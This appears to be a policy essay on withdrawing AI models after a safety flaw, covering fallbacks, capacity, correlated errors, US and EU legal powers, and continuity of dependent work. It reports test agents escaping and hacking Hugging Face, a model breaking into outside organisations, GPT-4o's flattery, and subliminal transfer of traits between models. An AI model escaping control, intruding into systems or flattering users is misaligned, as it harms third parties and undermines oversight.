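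*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer service software, carefully replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team considered only models that had passed Verint's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and where the model could run. It ruled out two OpenAI models because they could not reliably produce the format the service needed, and another model because it was too slow. The team graded a sample of answers by hand to find out how far it could trust automatic grading, then tested the remaining models on a few hundred questions.

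The winner was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It answered correctly more often than Claude 3 Haiku, by roughly 6 to 10 percentage points, and cost less. Verint chose an Amazon model for requests that included files, which Qwen could not process. The old prompt worked well with most of the candidates, and rewriting it brought no clear improvement.

Verint, though, was replacing an old, small model with newer ones, and it knew in advance that the old one would be withdrawn. A company that lost the best model on the market would have fewer replacements to choose from and might have to accept worse answers. It could still do the slow parts of switching beforehand, such as reviewing security and writing test questions, because neither requires knowing when the model will be withdrawn.

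#### Changing models partway through

An emergency withdrawal would also interrupt some conversations. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of switching models mid-conversation by having one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. They tried all 72 ordered pairings of nine models, on 200 conversations from each of two tests, and compared the results with conversations that the second model had handled alone. About three-quarters of the pairings showed no statistically significant difference. On a test of following instructions, the effects ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The biggest gains came when a stronger model had begun the conversation, as would probably be the case if an older model took over from a newer one.

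Switching models can also cause problems when an agent is in the middle of its work. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the model partway through a series of linked tasks, such as buying several products within one budget. The new model tended to copy habits from the old model's record, including how carefully the old model had checked the budget. A small model given the full record of a much larger one completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks on average. When given only a summary, it copied fewer habits but completed 14.7%.

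A full record is therefore useful if the provider has withdrawn a well-behaved model because outsiders were misusing it. If the model itself was misbehaving, the fallback model might pick up the same behavior from the record, so a summary would be safer, even though the fallback would perform worse. Choi and colleagues studied harmless habits, so it is only a guess that dangerous ones would spread this way.

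After the June suspension, Gartner advised companies to choose a fallback for each kind of work according to the risk, rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to models in its Opus or Sonnet series. It also advised them to pause any work that could not tolerate a change in quality or safety behaviour, some of which only people could take over.

### Whether the other models could take the extra requests

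Even customers who are ready to move need somewhere to go. Suppose that total demand for AI is 1, that a provider serving a share s of it closes, and that its rivals are using a fraction u of their capacity. The rivals were already serving 1 − s, so their full capacity is (1 − s)/u. Their spare capacity is

(1 − s)/u − (1 − s) = (1 − s)(1 − u)/u.

If s is 0.3 and u is 0.8, the rivals can take on another 0.175 of total demand. The closed provider's customers need 0.3, so 0.125, or 12.5% of all demand, goes unserved. The rivals can absorb everyone only if s ≤ 1 − u, the same kind of limit that applies to spare airline seats. The table gives the unserved share for other values. All of these numbers are illustrative.

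| Closed provider's share of demand | Rivals using 60% of capacity | Rivals using 80% | Rivals using 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | None |
| 30% | None | 12.5% | 22% |
| 55% | 25% | 44% | 50% |

The last row uses Anthropic's share of spending in Menlo Ventures' figures. Spending is a poor measure of computing because expensive models bring in more money per request, so the row indicates only how serious the closure of the largest provider might be.

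The rivals' utilisation is hard to measure from outside. Datadog found that 5% of its customers' calls to AI models failed in February 2026, and that 60% of those failures came from rate limits, which reject requests once a customer has sent too many. In March 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused nearly a third of the failures, or about 8.4 million errors. Datadog blames the providers' limited capacity. A customer can also reach its own quota while the provider has idle machines, so these errors can't be used to calculate utilisation. They do suggest that capacity was sometimes tight even with every large provider running.

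The formula leaves out several ways to cope. Some work can wait until night, providers can ration their heaviest users, and many people could make do with a smaller model that needs less computing. Rationing might affect few customers, since Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Rivals could perhaps also rent the closed provider's machines from the cloud companies that own them, though not overnight. But software that receives an error often repeats the request automatically, which adds to the load when spare capacity is lowest.

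All of this applies to closing a provider, but not to withdrawing one model. Users can be served more easily after a model is withdrawn than after an aircraft is grounded, because the airline loses the aircraft's seats while the AI provider keeps its chips and can use them to run an older model. If the older model needs no more computing per request, the provider can serve as many requests as before, and its rivals need no spare capacity.

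The June order was of this milder kind, and it affected a model that most businesses could easily do without. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the month after Fable 5 returned, it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. (Tokens are the pieces of text that providers count to measure and charge for use.) GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made up 25% of the tokens that businesses bought from OpenAI. Replacing a model with a quarter of a provider's traffic would be harder, but the provider would still have the machines to do it.

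### Whether the fallback has the same flaw

Southwest's older 737s did not share the MAX's flaw. AI models from different companies make the same mistakes surprisingly often, so users who switch to another company's model may still encounter the flaw that led to the withdrawal.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random guessing would produce 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where it would produce 13%.

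Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more on the first leaderboard and 7 more on the second, after adjusting for other features such as accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when different companies had built them. The models good enough to replace a withdrawn one are therefore also the most likely to repeat its mistakes.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, and that companies then trained them in similar ways to be helpful. But part of this correlation comes from the measure, because an event that nobody could have foreseen gives even sensible forecasters working separately an error in the same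 direction.

#### How much a different family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why a pair of models might accept the same false claim. Each model makes mistakes, so some will coincide by chance, and the errors may also be correlated. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

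p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In tests of 15 open-weight models from five families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. If each model accepted 10% of false claims, a fallback from another family would accept about a third of the false claims that the withdrawn model accepted. That share would be 42% for a fallback from the same family and 10% for one whose errors were independent.

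In the actual tests, the benefit was smaller still. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

#### What happens when many organisations use similar models

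Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring, with 20 models rating 60 real résumés against real job descriptions. Each simulated employer picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if 20 employers had chosen applicants at random.

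Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and good human recruiters would also have rejected them. But the simulation shows how a flaw shared by several models could persist after one is withdrawn. If one model unfairly rejected a group of applicants and an employer replaced it with a rival company's model, the new model might still reject many of the same people.

#### Flaws that pass from one model to another

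Models can also acquire traits from each other in training, as Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often said cats, although the lists it was trained on contained only numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

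Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models whose training began from different random weights. They argued mathematically that when teacher and student start from the same weights, under certain conditions each step of training on the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, and so can transfer traits unrelated to that output.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In one test, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%, but only to 13% when they removed the standing instructions the student had seen in training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on.

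*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found subliminal learning in a small model with all its weights trained. It also found a weak effect between unrelated models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favour the chosen animal more than any untreated student did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% of students did, and the median increase was less than one percentage point.

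These experiments used modest models and harmless preferences, so they are weak evidence about whether a serious flaw would spread. They suggest the risk is greatest between closely related models, such as successive models from one provider. An older model cannot have inherited a flaw that first appeared in its successor, but a flaw found in the successor may have come from the older model.

Ordinary mistakes on test questions are only a rough guide to the flaws that would lead to a withdrawal. GPT-4o's flattery came from one update, so the previous version was a safe replacement. If a flaw came from a training method that every company uses, no recent model would be a safe replacement.

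### Whether competition already provides an alternative fleet

Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that users already have alternatives, because rivals sell comparable models and providers keep older ones running. Verint's experience supports this view, as does the fact that most software needs only a few lines changed to switch models. The June suspension drew a more mixed response. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes Denas Grybauskas of the data company Oxylabs, who said that businesses should diversify their providers, but also that the withdrawn models seemed "in a league of their own". If they were, a second provider could not have fully replaced them.

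Businesses' choices suggest that most work does not need the best model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes companies that make a cheaper model the default for all staff because it is good enough. The leading models still handled 45% of the tokens, so a large minority of the work might suffer from a downgrade. Even then, users would often lose quality or speed, which is closer to paying Southwest's higher fares than to being left at the airport.

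Users may not have an older version to turn to, because developers retire them. According to Kim, Anthropic retired every model in its Claude 3 series between October 2025 and April 2026, and OpenAI scheduled six older models to close on a single day in October 2026. A flaw that had gone unnoticed for a year might therefore be in every version still running. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of retired models, so it could in principle bring one back, much as Southwest postponed the retirement of some older aircraft. To do so, it would also need to have kept the model's software and safeguards.

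The easiest fallback is usually another model from the same provider, because the contract, data terms and connections are already in place. In Kim's study, only 8% of the changes that named a new model moved to a different provider, while 16% added a second provider alongside the first. But a model from the same provider is more likely to share the original model's flaw, and it is no help if the provider closes. A company that uses a model for important work would do better to prepare two fallbacks, an earlier version from its current provider and a model from another provider.

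On balance, the premise that users have "no alternative fleet" is wrong for most withdrawals of a single model, as long as an earlier version without the flaw is still available. It is probably right, at least for the first weeks, if a provider as large as Anthropic or OpenAI suddenly closes.

Outages could test the second judgement. When a large provider goes down for several hours, a monitoring company such as Datadog could check whether rate-limit errors rise at its rivals during the same hours. A sharp rise would mean that the rivals have little spare capacity. No rise would be weaker evidence that they have enough, because many customers wait for a short outage to end. Providers could settle the question more directly by telling a regulator, in confidence, how much of their capacity they use at the busiest times.

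Customers can test their fallbacks by moving a live workflow to the second model for a day, without warning the staff who run it, and comparing the number of tasks completed and the errors made. This test would not reveal a flaw that both models share. To find one, somebody has to run the cases that led to the withdrawal on each candidate replacement, as Anthropic did with the software flaws in Amazon's report. Ideally, someone other than the provider would do this before millions of users had switched.

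## Who may order a model withdrawn

Even if every user has a good fallback, somebody still has to order the withdrawal. No single regulator could ground the MAX everywhere, yet dozens had banned it from their airspace before the FAA acted. This weakens the pessimistic argument, which depends on the assumption that nobody will order an AI model withdrawn because authority over AI is scattered among companies and governments.

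### Why scattered authority helped to ground the MAX

Dividing authority among national regulators probably made the 2019 grounding faster. China's cautious regulator could ban the aircraft without asking the FAA, and did so on Monday, while the FAA waited until Wednesday for data. Each ban also made the aircraft less useful, since an airline needs permission at both ends of a route, and put more pressure on the remaining regulators to justify letting it fly. If the world had relied on the FAA alone, every airline could have kept flying its MAX jets for two more days.

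This worked because a ban on an aircraft mostly protects the country that imposes it. A MAX barred from Irish airspace cannot crash in Ireland, whatever other countries allow. Once enough countries had banned it, the aircraft had almost nowhere to fly.

A national ban on an AI model works the same way if the model harms the people who use it. A country that had blocked GPT-4o during the few days when it flattered users excessively would have protected its own residents, apart from those who disguised their location. But if the danger is that criminals will use a model to break into computers, a national ban protects hardly anyone. The criminals can use the model from a country that still allows it and attack a hospital in a country that does not. Cautious governments then have to wait for the one government that can order the provider to stop everywhere, which for most leading hosted models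 is the United States.

A government that acts alone also puts its own companies at a disadvantage. That was bearable for an aircraft that made 1% of the world's flights, but it would be much harder to bear for a model that many industries use.

### The legal basis of the June letter

The FAA grounded the MAX under a statute written for aviation emergencies. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used export law to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That law exists to keep goods and know-how away from adversaries, and it is doubtful whether it covers what he did.

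The Commerce Department never published Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June 2026, but Bloomberg did four days later. Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He cited two provisions.

One was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows the bureau, Commerce's export-control agency, to notify a company individually that it needs a licence. The bureau must base the notice on an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for, or diverted to, military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. By default, the bureau refuses such licences, so the requirement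 is close to a ban.

Lutnick's letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies, except lawful permanent residents of the United States. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls his choice of provision odd and notes that he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. His best answer is probably the risk of diversion, since anyone with an account could pass the model's answers to a Chinese intelligence agency. When he let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations on 26 June, he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios. But the same reasoning would allow Commerce to cut off every foreign user of almost any capable product, which would leave the regulation's list of countries with little purpose.

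The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), requires the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and permits interim controls, such as informing a person that a licence is required. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the June controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right if an earlier review had already identified a category of technology that includes these models, but otherwise it is hard to see how the provision applies.

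The statute also bars Commerce from controlling anything described in another law, section 1702(b), which protects "informational materials" from sanctions. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the export rules as lacking this protection, but the statute Lutnick cited includes it. So if a court decided that a model's answers are informational materials, that statute would not support his order.

#### Whether using a model is an "export"

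A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model never receive the model, only its answers. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- The weights. These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the provider's servers, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with them, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.
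- Particular answers. Export rules define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. An answer that helped somebody build one might therefore count. To ban all foreign use on this ground, though, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about exactly that.
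- Any use at all. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend them to remote use of controlled technology. Lawmakers would hardly have needed it if existing law already did so.

The Harvard Law Review essay discusses the third possibility in more detail. For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relies on the rule on deemed exports, which applies only when there is a "release" of technology or source code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that even a brief look at an item is not necessarily one. The Bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

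Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code and expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving users access to a model a release.

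This is convincing, at least for users inside the United States. For users abroad, it depends on whether Anthropic sent the model out of the country, and serving it from American machines does not obviously count as sending it. If a cloud partner ran copies in foreign data centres, moving the weights there would look much more like an export.

Rozenshtein calls the legal basis "plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay calls it "novel and uncertain". Timing explains part of the difference. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before the letter became public, when Commerce might still have been relying on a theory about dangerous answers. The letter instead required a licence for the models themselves.

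Commerce had used "is informed" letters before, mainly to stop companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also describes controlling access to a model as unprecedented.

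#### The Legion lawsuit

A court might have settled some of this. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also raised the argument about informational materials.

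A week later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That probably left the judge little to decide, and no ruling appears to have followed. Legion could still argue that there is a dispute to decide, because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

These doubts did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic complied the same evening because it faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed and a long court case if it sued. A weak legal basis is more likely to matter if an order lasts for months, or if the next provider has less reason to stay on good terms with the government.

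### What else American authorities can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, is the American body best placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, but it cannot withdraw one. It tests leading models under agreements with their developers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says CAISI has no authority to restrict these models and describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that no published standard connects CAISI's findings to any consequence. A bad test result might therefore lead to an order like Lutnick's or to no action.

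President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the letter. It required agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework under which companies could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. The National Security Agency runs the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers. The order does not create a power to withdraw a model after release.

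A provider can withdraw its own model without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did with the faulty version of GPT-4o. This may become harder when the users are military or intelligence staff. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the June order tells national-security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their staff depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval". *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) notes the irony that the government then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum forbids companies to do to the United States. Under the memorandum, a provider that discovered a serious flaw in a model the armed forces were using might have to persuade officials before switching it off for them.

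By August 2026, Congress had not created a general power to withdraw AI models, and *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) urged it to do so that month. The Remote Access Security Act would give export controls a firmer legal basis, but it would still be a law about foreigners, so it would not address a model that endangered Americans at home. The "AI Kill Switch" bill that lawmakers were preparing in August seems closer to a general withdrawal power, judging by its name.

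States can regulate and sue AI companies, and a court could in principle order a provider to stop offering a model to one state's residents. But a lawsuit is a slow way to deal with an emergency, and the provider could keep the model running everywhere else. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would also limit states' power for three years by overriding their laws on developing models, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka.

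### The European Union's power to recall a model

European law is clearer. The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include Claude and GPT. Under Article 93 of the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may request a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate".

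The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can back a request with a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

The usual procedure is slow. The Commission can demand documents and test the model, either itself or through independent experts. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to reduce the risk, and can then make those promises binding. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

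The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, also provides a faster procedure. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find that the provider appears to have broken the Act.

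The Commission's power under the AI Act to order a model withdrawn is the closest equivalent anywhere to the FAA's emergency order. But the Commission must identify an apparent breach of the Act, while the FAA did not have to find that Boeing had broken a rule. A provider might follow every procedure in the Act and still release a model with a dangerous flaw that nobody had foreseen. In practice the Commission could probably find an apparent breach, because the Act requires companies that build the most capable models to evaluate and limit the models' dangers, but its lawyers would have to make that case during the emergency.

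| | FAA order, 2019 | Commerce letter, June 2026 | Commission's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority must find | An emergency in air safety | An unacceptable risk of use by certain countries' military intelligence | A risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act |
| Who can be covered | US airlines anywhere, and everyone in US territory | All foreign nationals, and in June everyone | Users in the EU |
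| How to challenge it | A federal appeals court, within 60 days | Unclear, though one customer sued | The EU's courts |
| Used against a deployed AI model | Not applicable | Yes | Not yet |

#### From a warning to possible investigations

The Commission first publicly linked recalls to particular incidents on 11 September, after a series of reports that OpenAI's agents had misused or attacked other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers it was "high time" to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

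The Commission then acted more cautiously, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about two incidents from the summer. In one, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model under test had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

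On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month, or perhaps in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

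These investigations may lead to fines, but they are a poor test of the recall power. The agents caused the damage while the companies were testing them, before or apart from any sale to the public. Both companies could have run the same tests even if the Commission had already removed their products from the European market.

### Home governments and everyone else

The AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. However, the Commission can only require the provider to withdraw the model from that market. A provider could comply by refusing requests from Europe and continue to offer the model elsewhere. This would be much easier than meeting Lutnick's demand, since providers can estimate where a request comes from far more reliably than they can check a user's nationality. Some Europeans would presumably get round the block by disguising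 their location.

The provider's home government has more power because it can threaten the company, including its managers and its headquarters. Lutnick stopped both models worldwide with one letter. The Commission could get the same result only if the provider chose to withdraw the model everywhere. The provider might do so if the flaw was serious and obvious, as Boeing did when it recommended suspending the entire MAX fleet once the FAA had decided to act.

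European politicians noticed the imbalance in June, but they worried more about losing a model they wanted than about being unable to stop one they feared. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call and said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Rennolds quotes him, among others, in *'Wake-up call'*. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said that Europe could not settle for being an open market for technologies that others control. Geert Wilders, the leader of the Dutch far right, wanted Fable 5 back and wanted the Netherlands to develop its own models faster.

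Official bodies were more restrained. The Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, saw the order as a step towards making it normal for a government to cut off foreigners' access to services.

*The Anthropic episode*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), disputes that Washington had used a kill switch against Europe. The models were just as unavailable in the United States, and the order probably applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool officials could use immediately. This explanation is more likely, since officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 altogether. But it would not reassure a European hospital much, because the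 model would stop working whatever the motive.

Some European researchers wanted heavy joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Contracts alone look like weak protection, since Legion had one and still lost Fable 5. A trade agreement with the United States would bind the government that gives the orders, provided that government honored it. A European model would protect users from US orders, but a European government could then stop that model everywhere.

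Foreign customers may also turn to open-weight models, which no American authority can recall. Maldonado calls the June order a gift to the Chinese companies that develop them.

### The case for a statute

Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the government have such a power. He wanted qualified outsiders to test advanced models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment". He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, who quotes the essay, agrees that Congress will have to set standards and a process if Washington is to switch models on and off.

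The Atlantic Council has the most detailed proposal. Congress would require public criteria for restricting a model, including which abilities trigger a review, how serious a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. CAISI would assess the model, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict it only based on CAISI's written finding. In an emergency, the government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

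Maldonado would add intermediate steps. Officials would first tell the provider about a jailbreak in confidence and set a deadline for repairing its safeguards. If the provider missed the deadline, officials could require it to restrict the dangerous ability or limit the model to approved customers. They would order a complete shutdown only when there was a credible risk of catastrophe.

Most of this would have improved the June order. Anthropic would have known what it had to repair, and other providers could have learned from the outcome. But two of the Atlantic Council's conditions are too strict for a safety power. If the government had to show ongoing harm, it could not withdraw a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon until somebody had started to use it that way. A risk of serious damage, as in the European rule, is a better threshold. The other condition demands new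 evidence every 30 days, but the MAX took twenty months to repair, and the original evidence was a good reason to keep it grounded throughout. It would make more sense to require the government to show at each renewal that the danger remained.

In an emergency, there may also be no time to give notice before an order takes effect. The FAA's procedure seems better, because its order took effect at once and anyone affected could challenge it afterwards. For a hosted model, a court could reverse a mistaken order within days and the provider could switch the model back on.

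A statute would also have to define a dangerous model. Hoefer describes two approaches. The government could restrict a model only if the model gave adversaries something they could not already get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Officials might drift towards the second approach because it is easier to administer. The first requires up-to-date knowledge of what every other model in the world can do.

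### The case against, and political misuse

The main argument against a statute is that a government could use it to punish companies it dislikes. The worry is realistic. Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", according to Fortune (2026), and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the June order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, according to Hendrix. An official who can withdraw a model can also threaten to do so to obtain concessions unrelated to safety.

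One advantage of a legally doubtful power is that companies can contest it. If Congress gave Commerce clear authority, an order like Lutnick's would be much harder to overturn in court. Congress might also grant the power without the safeguards, or a later Congress might remove them.

Providers might also become less open. Amazon's warning about a flaw in Fable 5 led to the model's worldwide removal within a day. Maldonado and the Atlantic Council worry that companies will report fewer problems if their reports can lead to a shutdown. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty, but a crash is hard to hide, whereas a jailbreak may be known only to the people who found it.

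The government has already used this power without a statute, which weakens these objections. Without a law that sets limits, it will probably issue more improvised orders, each of which makes the next seem more normal. Even the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulation, responded to the June order by saying that Congress must act. On balance, a statute is better if it includes the safeguards.

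Independence is the hardest safeguard to design. Under the Atlantic Council's plan, Commerce could not restrict a model without a written finding from CAISI, but CAISI is part of Commerce. Had the plan been in force in June, CAISI's staff would have been writing a finding for the Secretary who signed the letter. Amodei's proposal for outside testers deals with this better, as long as neither the provider nor the government can choose testers who will give the answer it wants. A judge with access to the classified evidence could also review each order within a few days, and lift it if the government had treated one company's model more harshly than a rival's equally dangerous model.

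## Whether dependent work can stop

A court that reviews a withdrawal order within days can limit the damage from a mistaken order, but customers still lose the model for those days. According to the pessimistic argument, some of their work cannot pause even that long. Yet in most cases where people have lost a model they were using, the work continued, though often more slowly or less well. The difficult cases are those where delay could injure somebody and people cannot do the work fast enough without the model.

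### What happens to the work

Some work can wait. An insurer that uses a model to sort incoming claims can let them pile up for a few days, but it then has to clear the pile. If a claims arrive each day and the restored system can handle c a day, an interruption of T days leaves aT claims waiting, and clearing them takes

aT/(c − a) days.

Work that can be delayed for a weekend may not be able to wait a month, because a longer backlog takes longer to clear. Suppose that 1,000 claims arrive each day and the insurer can handle 1,250. If it lost its model for 19 days, as Fable 5's users did, it would need another 76 days to catch up. It could pay for more requests to the model, but the staff who deal with the sorted claims could not speed up as easily.

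Other work can go back to people. When the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's Claude models in March 2026, some staff returned to searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Going back to manual work requires enough people. Verint's question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month. If each person could answer 1,200 a month, replacing the service would take about 4,400 people, and nobody could hire and train that many in a week.

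A hospital that uses a model to watch its computer network for intruders at night can't postpone that work or give it to staff, because attackers will not wait for the model to return and no night shift can read millions of log entries. The hospital needs another model or simpler security software. Without either, it could disconnect some systems and work on paper, which is slow and can put patients at risk.

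### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to them. ChatGPT was about four months old, so the evidence comes from a time when use was light. But because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

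*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to measure how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers' output. It followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and compared the change in Italian users' output after the ban with the change in the other two countries over the same days. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days, then recovered. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

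Kreitmeir and Raschky did not reproduce the 50% figure in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaced their first paper, added Spain and raised the number of users to more than 36,000. Comparing the four working days before the ban with the four after it, they found no significant effect on overall output. Italian users became roughly a third less likely to close an "issue", a reported bug or task. But those with newer accounts, whom Kreitmeir and Raschky treat as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their code. The ChatGPT of 2023 may have given beginners faulty code that took more time to fix than it had saved, or it may simply have distracted them.

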